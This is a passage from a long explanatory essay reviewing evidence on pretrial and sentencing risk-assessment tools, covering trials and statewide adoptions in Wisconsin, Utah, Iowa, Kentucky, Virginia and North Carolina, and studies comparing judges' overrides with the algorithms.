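Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, since each person experiences only one decision. Imai and colleagues can still compare the average results of different ways of deciding, but they need two assumptions. The first is that the case file contains everything that linked a judge's decision to the defendant's likely behavior. This is more plausible in Utah than in Dane County, because Utah judges worked only from files, and the researchers obtained the same files. The researchers used an open-source language model to turn the officers' written accounts into data. The second assumption is that a court measures harm by adding separate amounts for what happened and for what would have happened under a different decision. The court may care about both, but the weight it gives one can't depend on the other.

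The second assumption still allows a court to account for regret. Suppose that two people receive cash bail and neither commits a crime, but the first would have offended without bail and the second would not. An ordinary loss calculation treats the two cases alike. The triage framework allows a court to count the second bail order as worse because it was unnecessary.

Imai and colleagues then asked whether judges in Utah did better with or without the PSA under many settings of these weights. They varied the harm assigned to a bail order from zero to the harm of a new crime. The more harm they assigned to bail, the wider the range of other settings in which judges did better with the PSA, because judges who saw it used bail less. Adding a small amount of regret also favored the PSA, but adding more favored it less, because their formula then also penalized releases in cases where bail would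 have prevented a crime. For many settings, the data did not show whether judges did better with or without the PSA.

By the trial's raw rates, the PSA led to 5.3 fewer orders for bail or detention per 100 defendants and about 0.8 more people with a new arrest, though the second number may be due to chance. If both estimates are right, one additional person was arrested for every six or seven orders avoided. Whether a county should want the PSA then depends on whether it considers six or seven such orders worse than one new arrest. If the true increase in arrests is at the top of its uncertainty interval, there would be one for about every two orders avoided, and many more people would object to the PSA. If there is no increase, the PSA is better for anyone who thinks that bail does some harm.

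Imai and colleagues say that decision-makers should use their own values to decide how heavily to weigh each harm. The committees that write release recommendations already do this, usually without stating the weights. The paper presents a method for evaluating decisions and does not build a scoring tool for any jurisdiction, so courts cannot buy a triage score yet.

### Iowa

The same research group began trials in two Iowa counties in 2018, Polk in January and Linn in July. It planned to randomize for two years and then follow people for another two. But the foundation that had paid for the PSA's development asked for a report by December 2018, before most of the necessary data existed.

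Griffin, Greiner and colleagues' (2018) *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* contains numbers that its authors explicitly decline to endorse. In Polk County, police made new arrests in 20.5% of cases with the PSA and 17.9% without it (p = 0.03). People in the PSA group also spent 2.2 fewer days in jail on average (p = 0.001). In Linn County, the PSA group had fewer new arrests and spent 2.8 more days in jail on average, but neither difference was statistically significant.

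The Polk County results on arrests, which count against the tool, and on jail days, which favor it, are both unreliable. The analysis included only cases that had already ended, which were probably the simpler ones, with less serious charges and shorter criminal records. It tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The first version also had data problems and had to be replaced within three weeks. For instance, it included about 1,100 cases in which the defendant had pleaded guilty at the first hearing and so had no pretrial period in which to offend or miss court.

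The report does show that judges' agreement with the tool can vary widely within one state. Where judges had the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendations in 58% of cases in Polk County and 83% in Linn County. Linn County had too few disagreements for Griffin and colleagues to study usefully.

They asked Iowa to let the trials finish. In May 2019, the news site Bleeding Heartland quoted that request in an email asking about an end to the PSA's use (*Q regarding end to public safety assessment*, 2019). Final results from Iowa do not appear to have been published.

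Dane County finished its trial and expanded its use of the PSA without waiting for the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. The evaluators delivered their final report four years later.

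## What happened when whole states adopted risk scores

Virginia and Kentucky adopted risk scores statewide years before the trials in Dane County and Utah began. Lawmakers in both states wanted to incarcerate fewer people and hoped the scores would help judges identify who could safely be kept out of jail or prison. Neither state ran a statewide trial, so researchers have had to compare outcomes before and after adoption, or for people on either side of a score cutoff. These comparisons are less reliable than a randomized trial, but they cover far more cases and show what happened beyond the first year or two.

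### Kentucky

Kentucky courts have had some kind of pretrial risk tool since the 1970s, but judges used it inconsistently. By 2010, jails and prisons had grown for a decade and were straining the state budget. A law that took effect in June 2011 made the score a mandatory part of every bail decision. It also set a default of immediate release without a money bond for defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk, though judges could override it.

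The main study of the law, Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), used data on more than a million cases. Judges would have released 90% of defendants without requiring money if they had always followed the default, but they released 29% that way.

The law changed decisions at first. In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). But the share who got out of jail before trial rose by only about four points, from 63% to 67%. In a policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full adherence would have raised that share by 37 points among low- and moderate-risk defendants.

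The share of defendants who didn't have to pay bail rose by 13 points, but the share who went home rose by only four, because many defendants can afford it. About nine of every 13 people who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. Keeping that money matters to a poor family, but releasing these people without bail didn't reduce the number of people in jail.

Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Some increase is likely whenever courts release more people, even if they choose well whom to release. In the New York bail simulation, the model avoided an increase by detaining riskier people in place of safer ones. Kentucky's judges may have done some of this too, but not enough to keep the two rates from rising.

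Judges also varied widely in how often they released low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some did so for more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37%, overruling the law's default about two-thirds of the time. A statewide average can hide unequal effects when judges in some regions adopt a reform and those in others ignore it. If the regions that adopt it have mostly white defendants, the statewide racial gap widens even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. A 2019 draft by Stevenson and Doleac reports that research on pretrial scores has found this kind of widening, largely because of regional differences in adoption.

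### Why a short trial would have overstated the effect

Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without bail had disappeared. The overall release rate fell even sooner, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

A trial that ended after a few months would have measured an effect of about 13 percentage points on release without bail. A county that based its next five years of jail budgets on this figure would have planned for too few prisoners, because by 2016 the effect was below 6.5 points. The same problem could affect the Dane County results, since the most detailed data on how the PSA changed decisions there come from the trial's first year.

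The later figures are also weaker evidence of the law's effect than the early ones. A jump in the month a law takes effect is hard to attribute to anything else, but over five years the mix of crimes, the judges and the drug trade may all change. The low release rate a few years later shows that the law didn't achieve its purpose, a lasting increase in releases, but it doesn't show that the law backfired.

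In Kentucky, the effect of the score also can't be separated from the effect of the default recommendation that came with it. Albright found that the recommendation itself made judges more lenient in borderline cases.

### Virginia

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crime and required people to serve at least 85% of their terms. To free up prison beds, the legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. It asked a new sentencing commission to build a tool that would identify the quarter with the lowest risk. After a pilot in six court circuits, the commission introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

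The tool predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. It applied to people convicted of drug offenses, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and whose recommended sentence under state guidelines was jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. If the total fell below a cutoff, they ticked a box on the cover sheet that recommended an "alternative punishment". This recommendation, known as diversion, meant probation or something similar for people facing jail. For people facing prison, it could also mean a shorter term in jail. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

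The main evaluation is *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the published version of the 2019 draft. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation affected sentencing by comparing people just below the cutoff with people just above it. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were similar in age, record and race, and there was no sign that officials adjusted the points to get the result they wanted.

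Even so, judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, compared with 16% of those it did not recommend. Most of that gap probably exists because people with low scores had shorter records, which judges would have noticed without the tool.

As in Kentucky, the chance of diversion depended heavily on the judge. The strictest judge diverted around 20% of low-risk defendants and the most lenient almost 70%. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* also found that use of the tool varied greatly and that judges were divided about it. Prosecutors share responsibility for the low adherence, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence already agreed. About 30% of the people who seemed eligible never received a score, partly because the records do not identify eligibility exactly. The commission's staff said officials were more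 likely to skip the score when a plea deal had fixed the sentence.

### No fall in incarceration or reoffending

To estimate the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes among eligible defendants with changes among people convicted of felonies the tool did not cover. The figures below come from the article's online appendix (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), which uses about 64,700 cases from the two years before and the two years after adoption. The ranges are based on the appendix's standard errors.

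| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 percentage points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Length of sentence | 4% longer | 0.4% shorter to 9% longer |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 percentage points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

The tool was supposed to reduce incarceration, but these results make even a small reduction unlikely. They are also much more precise than the Dane County results on new arrests. Before the reform, roughly 12 to 16% of nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction within three years, and a fall of even one percentage point would be hard to reconcile with the data. Some of the alternative checks in the appendix found small but statistically significant increases in reoffending, including a rise of 1.6 percentage points when the three years started at release from custody. Others found no detectable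 change, so the results don't establish that the tool increased crime.

The recommendation kept some people out of jail without lowering the total. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to judges also reacting when the box was empty. The commission meant the tick as a reason for leniency and gave the empty box no meaning. But a judge who knew that low-risk defendants got a tick could infer that a defendant without one was not low-risk. After adoption, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest.

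That should still have reduced crime if the score picked out the right people. Stevenson and Doleac examined three reasons it might not have.

### Leniency toward the young

Young people commit more crime, so almost every risk tool gives youth a lot of weight. In Virginia, being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier stays in jail or prison added only 9. Judges, however, have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because a 19-year-old is more impulsive and more easily led than a 40-year-old, and so less to blame.

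The judges' decisions fit this explanation. Among people with the same risk score and guideline sentence, judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. Among defendants who had the same judge, young people's sentences were about 23% shorter, according to the published appendix. Women and unemployed people also received shorter sentences, as would be expected if judges were considering hardship as well as risk.

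Judges may instead have been correcting the score when they could see that a young defendant was safer than the points suggested. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built a second prediction model from the court files. Its predictions did not explain which defendants judges diverted. This counts against the idea that judges were correcting errors visible in the files, but they may have known things the files left out. The pattern also doesn't prove that blame was the motive. A judge might instead think that prison does lasting damage to a teenager.

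Judges only partly offset the higher risk scores that the tool gave young defendants. After adoption, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by about four percentage points relative to older defendants. Some judges may not have realized how much age contributed to a high score. A survey cited by the Prison Policy Initiative (2018) found that only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with the tool. A judge who doesn't know what goes into the score may read it as evidence of bad character and punish young defendants more harshly because of their age.

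Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. Defendants under 23 would have become 8 to 16 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, depending on what sentences the simulation assigned. Part of this relative increase would have come from incarcerating fewer older defendants. Total incarceration would have fallen by 7 to 19 percentage points in three of the four versions in the appendix and risen by about five in the fourth. Full adherence could therefore have achieved much of what the legislature wanted, but in a way many people would find unfair.

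About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, so judges' reluctance to jail young people limited the tool's effect. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance affects bail decisions, so the New York simulation may have counted some deliberate leniency as prediction error.

### Weak predictions

The score was not very accurate, with an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model used many more facts, including race, and reached only 0.591. Accuracy was therefore low because the people scored were all nonviolent offenders with broadly similar cases, and little in their records showed who would offend again, not because the commission had built a bad tool.

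The tool's low accuracy and the small change in judges' decisions may be enough to explain the result. Suppose the tool labels half of 1,000 defendants low risk, and 10% of that half would reoffend if free, compared with 15% of the others, which is roughly the gap an AUC of 0.58 implies. Suppose also that the recommendation keeps 6% of the low-risk group, or 30 people, out of jail, and judges jail 30 of the others instead. Even if jail stopped everyone in it from offending, only 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 fewer of the 1,000 defendants would reoffend, a drop of 0.15 percentage points. The Virginia study could not have detected a drop that small.

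By this calculation, the benefit depends on how often judges follow the scores as well as how accurate the scores are. Even if judges had changed five times as many decisions, the benefit would have been less than one percentage point.

### Whether prison caused later crime

Prison may make people lose their jobs or introduce them to more serious criminals. If the tool led judges to imprison more high-risk people, and prison made those people more likely to reoffend, their later crimes could have canceled out the early benefit.

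If incarceration made people more likely to reoffend, those just above the cutoff, whom judges locked up more often, should have reoffended more in the long run. The 2019 draft instead found that incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. This result applies only to people near the cutoff, and a six-point difference in incarceration is small for estimating such an effect. Still, the idea that incarceration made people more likely to reoffend is the least convincing of the three explanations. The other two have direct support and probably worked together.

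### A tool that lengthened sentences on paper

Virginia adopted another tool in 2001, for people convicted of sex offenses. This time the commission wanted longer sentences. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50% or more, and a low score left the range unchanged. Yet according to the 2019 draft, after the tool was adopted, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24% shorter.

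Near the first cutoff, a higher score led to a longer sentence, so judges were taking the scores into account. But they seem to have shortened sentences for low scorers by more than they lengthened them for high scorers. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected them if someone they treated leniently reoffended. Kentucky's judges face elections, and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature every eight years, so one notorious case can end a career. If this explanation is right, judges used a tool designed to make sentences harsher as support for the leniency they already preferred.

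### Race in Virginia

Black defendants in Virginia had higher risk scores on average than white defendants, mainly because of differences in past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable statewide change in the racial gap in punishment, though the difference in ratings could have widened it. Their estimates can't rule out a moderate increase of around 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before Virginia adopted the tool.

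The draft also reports a separate analysis of the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff. In their courts, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points relative to white defendants', and their relative sentence length rose by about 17%. Part of the increase came from the scores and part from judges who were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores. The analysis was exploratory, and the incarceration result was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The abstract of the 2024 article does not mention this analysis. The findings are a reason to check for such effects wherever judges follow a tool closely, but they are not firm evidence that adherence makes racial gaps worse.

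A different study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions had results that sound more favorable. Tulane University (2024) reports that the recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes and 11% for fraud, though judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. These results are consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's findings, because a recommendation can help the people who receive it while total incarceration stays the same, if judges become stricter with everyone else.

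The tool's influence in Virginia appeared to decline over time, as in Kentucky. Pennsylvania's statewide sentencing tool may never have had much influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Interviews cannot measure its effect on sentences, but it is unlikely to have much effect if judges ignore it.

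### Mecklenburg County

The results look better in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in June 2014. The research organization MDRC studied 93,950 arrests there for *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019). After the change, courts set money bail less often and sent fewer people to jail. Court appearance rates hardly changed. New criminal charges were slightly more common than expected, but a change in the mix of cases may account for the increase.

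But the reductions in bail and jail came mainly from magistrates, who made their decisions before anyone had calculated a PSA score. In Mecklenburg, a magistrate decides soon after arrest whether to release a person or set bail. Staff prepare a PSA report only for people who are then booked into jail, and a judge sees it at their first hearing.

Along with introducing the score, the county trained court staff in risk-based decisions and encouraged them to assume that most people should be released without paying. New leaders soon made further changes. Redcross and colleagues therefore think these other reforms probably explain the reductions. They found little evidence that judges changed their decisions because of the PSA. The judges had used a different risk tool since 2011, so the study can show at most the effect of replacing one tool with another. Because magistrates were now releasing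 more people, the judges may also have been left with harder cases in which a score mattered less.

The study's design could not separate these causes either. The researchers extended the monthly trend from January 2012 to May 2014 through the end of 2015 and counted any departure from it as the effect of the reforms. That estimate would include the effects of anything else that changed in the summer of 2014. The study had no similar county without the PSA for comparison, and the earlier figures varied so much that the researchers chose not to report statistical significance.

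Once judges had the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendations in 61% of cases. When they disagreed, they were usually more lenient than the recommendation, whereas judges in Kentucky and Utah were mostly stricter. The difference could reflect the county's new attitude toward release or its strict framework, which automatically moved people charged with crimes such as robbery or domestic violence to tougher conditions.

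The risk tool's effect is also hard to isolate in New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included the tool but changed much else too. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the state's judges owe their jobs to governors, and that the governors of the time supported the reform. A court could measure the score's own effect by starting the training first and adding the score a year later, or by showing the score in a random half of cases once the training is complete.

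## When officials override the tool, are their decisions better?

Kentucky's judges overruled the state's default about two-thirds of the time, and Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the diversions their tool recommended. Those overrides may have been wise, since a judge can know things about a defendant that a checklist leaves out, but they may also have lost much of the tools' potential benefit.

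Two careful studies of bail conflict less than they appear to, mainly because they compared judges with the tool in different ways. In a large mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to be exactly as lenient as each judge and found that nine out of ten judges did worse than the tool they were overriding. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues took the tool's recommendations as written and found that the judge did better than the tool would have done alone, at least at avoiding needless cash bail.

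### One city's judges against its algorithm

The city was among the first in the country to give bail judges a risk tool, which it built and tested on local defendants. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Like the PSA, the tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and their risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants who scored a 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

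Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place over video and lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. The report gave the scores and the facts behind them, as well as facts the tool did not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial officer that the person might hurt someone.

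Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. 12% of the people it recommended releasing stayed in jail, and 54% of those it recommended detaining got out. These figures count people who paid bail as released and those who couldn't as detained.

To separate skill at prediction from leniency, the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The measure of skill is

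misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

where misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive result means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

For the defendants below each risk cutoff, the paper draws a line through the results of strict and lenient judges and extends it to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had released them all. It then corrects for chance, because a judge with a few hundred cases can look good or bad through luck.

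On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 3.4. That is roughly 300 more missed court dates and new arrests a year. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the interval is very wide, from about 42% to 97%.

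The estimates of 2.4 points and 69% come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of their 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* article, where they also report that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The algorithm was only slightly better than chance by this measure, so a judge could do worse than chance by being just a little worse than the algorithm. If the city had released exactly the people the tool recommended for release, 13.8% of them would have committed misconduct, compared with 14.7% if it had released the same number at random. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have lowered the misconduct rate by only another 0.4 percentage points.

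### How far to trust the estimate

The paper's figures imply, oddly, that the defendants judges kept in jail were less likely to commit misconduct if released than the ones they let out. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the rate would have been only 14.7% with everyone released, then only about 9% of those in jail would have committed misconduct.

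That is possible but surprising, and it depends heavily on the 14.7% estimate. The top of its 95% interval is about 16.7%. If that were the misconduct rate with everyone released, about 20% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released, which would make them riskier than the people judges did release, as one would hope.

The estimate is low because misconduct rates were no higher among people released by lenient judges than among those released by strict judges. If strict judges had been jailing the riskiest people first, the lenient judges' rate should have been higher. The same pattern could appear if lenient judges were better at predicting misconduct, which would hide the effect of releasing riskier people. But the paper finds skilled judges at every level of leniency, which makes this explanation less likely.

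Without the extended line, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether everyone in jail would have behaved well or badly if released. Angelova and colleagues also tried a compromise, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best and worst about anyone that judge would still have detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This check is reassuring because, at the lower scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the researchers had little left to assume.

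Another possible objection is that the judges had other aims. The city's law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they have less room for other aims than judges do at sentencing. They might still worry more about violence than about missed hearings, so the paper repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct and for a measure that weighted offenses by their cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

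Racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the result either. Among people equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm did. But judges who predicted misconduct more accurately also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

### What the better judges did differently

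The better judges differed from the others in their use of facts that the tool left out. They overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for people with similar scores and records.

Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges and another to imitate the weaker ones, using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so facts the tool lacked must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have improved by mechanically following their own habits.

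Some of the differences between the weaker and better judges are visible in the case files. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with two characteristics that did predict misconduct: an accusation of violence against an adult and a warning from a pretrial officer.

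Weaker judges also overreacted when an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The paper found that weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges' rates hardly moved. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one for white defendants. The extra detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct.

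In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race.

The most important difference for policy may be how weaker and better judges used money bail. Weaker judges set it about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same score, and their results were particularly poor when they did. Better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. The tool never recommended money bail, and the report didn't cover defendants' finances, so a judge who set bail had to guess who could pay it. Some people the judge meant to hold would have paid and been released, while others the judge meant to release would have stayed in jail because they couldn't pay. Some of the poor prediction measured in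 the study may be wrong guesses about who could pay. If so, a court could prevent much of the harm by restricting money bail, without forcing judges to follow the tool.

Judges' experience, sex, race, political party, law degrees and past work as prosecutors did not predict their skill, so it would be hard to pick the better judges from their backgrounds. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this result was only just statistically significant, and the paper tested several traits on just 62 judges.

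### Judge alone, judge with the PSA, and PSA alone

In the Dane County trial, the judge received the PSA printout in a random half of cases, so the trial can measure how the PSA changed the number of needless bail orders and the number of new arrests of people released without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. They also found no clear sign that the judge overrode the PSA in the right cases, either when it recommended bail or when it recommended release.

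No part of the trial let the PSA decide by itself, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have done. The counts in an earlier version of their paper help show how this works. Among the 943 people whose judge had no printout, the judge and the PSA disagreed about 284:

- The PSA recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released without it. Police records show which of them were arrested again.
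- The PSA recommended release for 89 people whom the judge required to pay. Nobody knows what they would have done without bail.

Suppose police rearrested 60 of the 195. The PSA would have demanded bail needlessly from the other 135. Even if all the judge's demands among the 89 were needless, the PSA alone would have made 46 more needless demands than the judge. The example doesn't show which would have missed more arrests, because the judge missed 60 and the PSA would have missed between 0 and 89.

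The real results show the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail, both overall and among men and non-white defendants. Differences in missed arrests were mostly too uncertain to interpret.

Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the example, the case most favorable to the PSA is that it prevents all 60 missed arrests but adds 46 needless bail orders. Even then, the judge is the better choice if a needless bail order is more than 1.3 times (60 ÷ 46) as bad as a missed arrest. Using the actual data and allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues put this threshold at 1.78. Below it, the data do not show which was better. They found no weighting between one-hundredth and a hundred at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

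The paper's main conclusion is that algorithms made less accurate decisions than the judge. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than a needless bail order should conclude only that the PSA would be harsher than the judge, with an unclear effect on crime.

The researchers also used the data to look for the best way to combine the judge and the PSA. The best rule they found would show the judge the PSA only when a defendant had fairly high scores for both missing court and new arrests, as well as the violence flag. This would prevent about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing it.

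### The language model

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Llama 3 (released by Meta in April 2024), could replace the judge. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked whether each person should pay bail. Like the PSA, it would have needlessly required bail from more people than the judge did, with no clear difference in missed arrests.

This is a weak test of what language models could do in court. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, and nobody had trained it on outcomes in Dane County. The prompt also left out what lawyers told the judge. A different prompt might have made the model more lenient.

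But a better model might not help much if it has only the same few facts. In Virginia, machine learning was barely more accurate than the state's checklist, even though it used many more facts. A language model's likely advantage is that it can read police reports, letters and hearing transcripts, but it had none of them in this experiment.

### How both studies can be right

Suppose a court has 100 defendants, and police would rearrest 21 of them if the court released everyone. The tool sorts the defendants into three groups.

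| Score | People | Would be arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 6 |
| Medium | 20 | 5 |
| High | 20 | 10 |

The committee that wrote the court's policy was cautious, so the tool recommends jail for everyone with a medium or high score. The judge is more lenient and jails 20 people, 8 of whom would have been arrested again if released. The next table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations under this policy and under one that recommends jail only for high scores.

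| Who decides | Jailed | Jailed needlessly | Released and arrested again | Arrest rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 13 | 16% |
| Tool as written | 40 | 25 | 6 | 10% |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 20 | 10 | 11 | 14% |

If a study takes the tool's recommendations as written, following them would jail 25 people needlessly, compared with 12 for the judge, and produce 31 errors in total, compared with the judge's 25. If a study instead compares them at the same release rate, the tool makes fewer errors of both kinds than the judge. The scores rank people better than the judge does, but the policy built on them is too harsh.

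Something like this may have happened in Dane County. The PSA recommended bail for about 36% of people, while the judge, when deciding without it, required bail from about 25%. Three-quarters of the people in the data had no new arrest, so almost any policy that required bail from so many more people would have required it unnecessarily more often. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended release for 84.5% of people and the judges released 83%, so the tool was about as lenient as the judges even before Angelova and colleagues adjusted it.

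The next step would be to raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended bail for the same share of people as the judge, 25%, and compare the two again. If the PSA did better than the judge, the county would have a reason to rewrite its grid rather than discard the scores. The gain might be small, because the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County.

Other differences between the places may also have contributed. The city built its tool from its own cases, while the PSA's developers used records from across the country. Judges in the city decided before hearing from anyone, whereas lawyers in Dane County could tell the judge about a defendant's job or family, and human discretion should help more when officials have more information. The studies also examined different decisions and outcomes. In the city, the decision was release or jail, and misconduct included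 missed court dates. The main Dane County comparison was between cash bail and release without it, and the outcome was new arrests.

The Dane County analysis also compares a single judge's decisions with and without the PSA. In the city, the defendant misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for a judge near the top of the range than for one near the bottom. If judges elsewhere vary that much, Dane County's judge could resemble the city's best 10%, and the same study with a different judge might favor the tool.

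### Evidence from other decisions

Research outside the courts also finds that overrides often do harm but sometimes reflect expertise. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse employees. In another study, many doctors who departed from the guidelines for a heart condition did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't apply. Radiologists who saw an algorithm's predictions made more correct decisions on average only if they also had contextual information about the patient.

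Laboratory experiments on crime prediction give less reason to trust overrides. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, volunteers who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but the algorithm alone was significantly better than both groups. In another, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. These experiments are a poor guide to the value of a good judge, because volunteers usually see only the facts that the algorithm has, while the city's better judges gained their advantage from outside information.

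### What a formula misses

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistently judges decide, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Rulings on similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

Most of the magistrates followed rules that could be written as a few yes-or-no questions about things like age and pending cases, but the rules differed from one magistrate to the next. Leaving a decision to "the judge's discretion" can therefore mean very different treatment depending on who is on duty. The study compares decisions, not outcomes, so it can't show whose rules were better.

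Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions did not fit any reasonable simple rule. Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of these and found an explanation for each. Some involved data-entry errors. In others, the person had charges outside the county that were missing from the data, or the magistrate mentioned a detail of the case that was not in the data. A risk score calculated from the same data would have had the same gaps. Catching wrong or incomplete records is therefore a good reason to let officials override a tool, even in a court where they are generally poor at judging who is dangerous.

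### Could a court give discretion only to judges who use it well?

Judges' skill was fairly stable in the mid-Atlantic city, which suggests that the differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one percentage point higher than the algorithm's in the earlier half, it was, on average, about 0.7 points higher in the later half.

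Even so, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to tell good judges from bad ones. A court that tried to take discretion away from its weakest judges would misidentify some of them, even with more than three years of data. It also couldn't identify them by their override rates, because better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often. How often judges agree with a tool partly reflects pressures unrelated to skill. Albright reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases, apparently by changing the consequences a judge might face for such a decision.

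The reasons for overrides may be easier to evaluate than the people who make them. If judges recorded why they departed from the tool, a court could pool all the cases in which a judge cited an out-of-state address, for example, and check whether those defendants missed court more often. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the facts that help, adding the most useful of those facts to the tool, and giving judges regular feedback about the people they released. Their study did not test any of these changes.

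## Why officials follow or ignore a recommendation

A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face angry news coverage and lose the next election. Judges are rarely criticized for jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because nobody can see what that person would have done outside. A recommendation affects how much blame a judge can expect if a released person commits a crime. A judge who followed advice to release can point to whoever wrote it, while a judge who rejected advice to detain may face worse criticism than if there had been no advice at all.

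Albright gives two examples of why officials might worry about blame. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail went on to kill. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. These examples show that officials have reason to worry about blame, but not how much it affects their decisions. Measuring that requires a case in which the advice changes but the information about risk stays the same.

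### Adding advice to scores that judges already had

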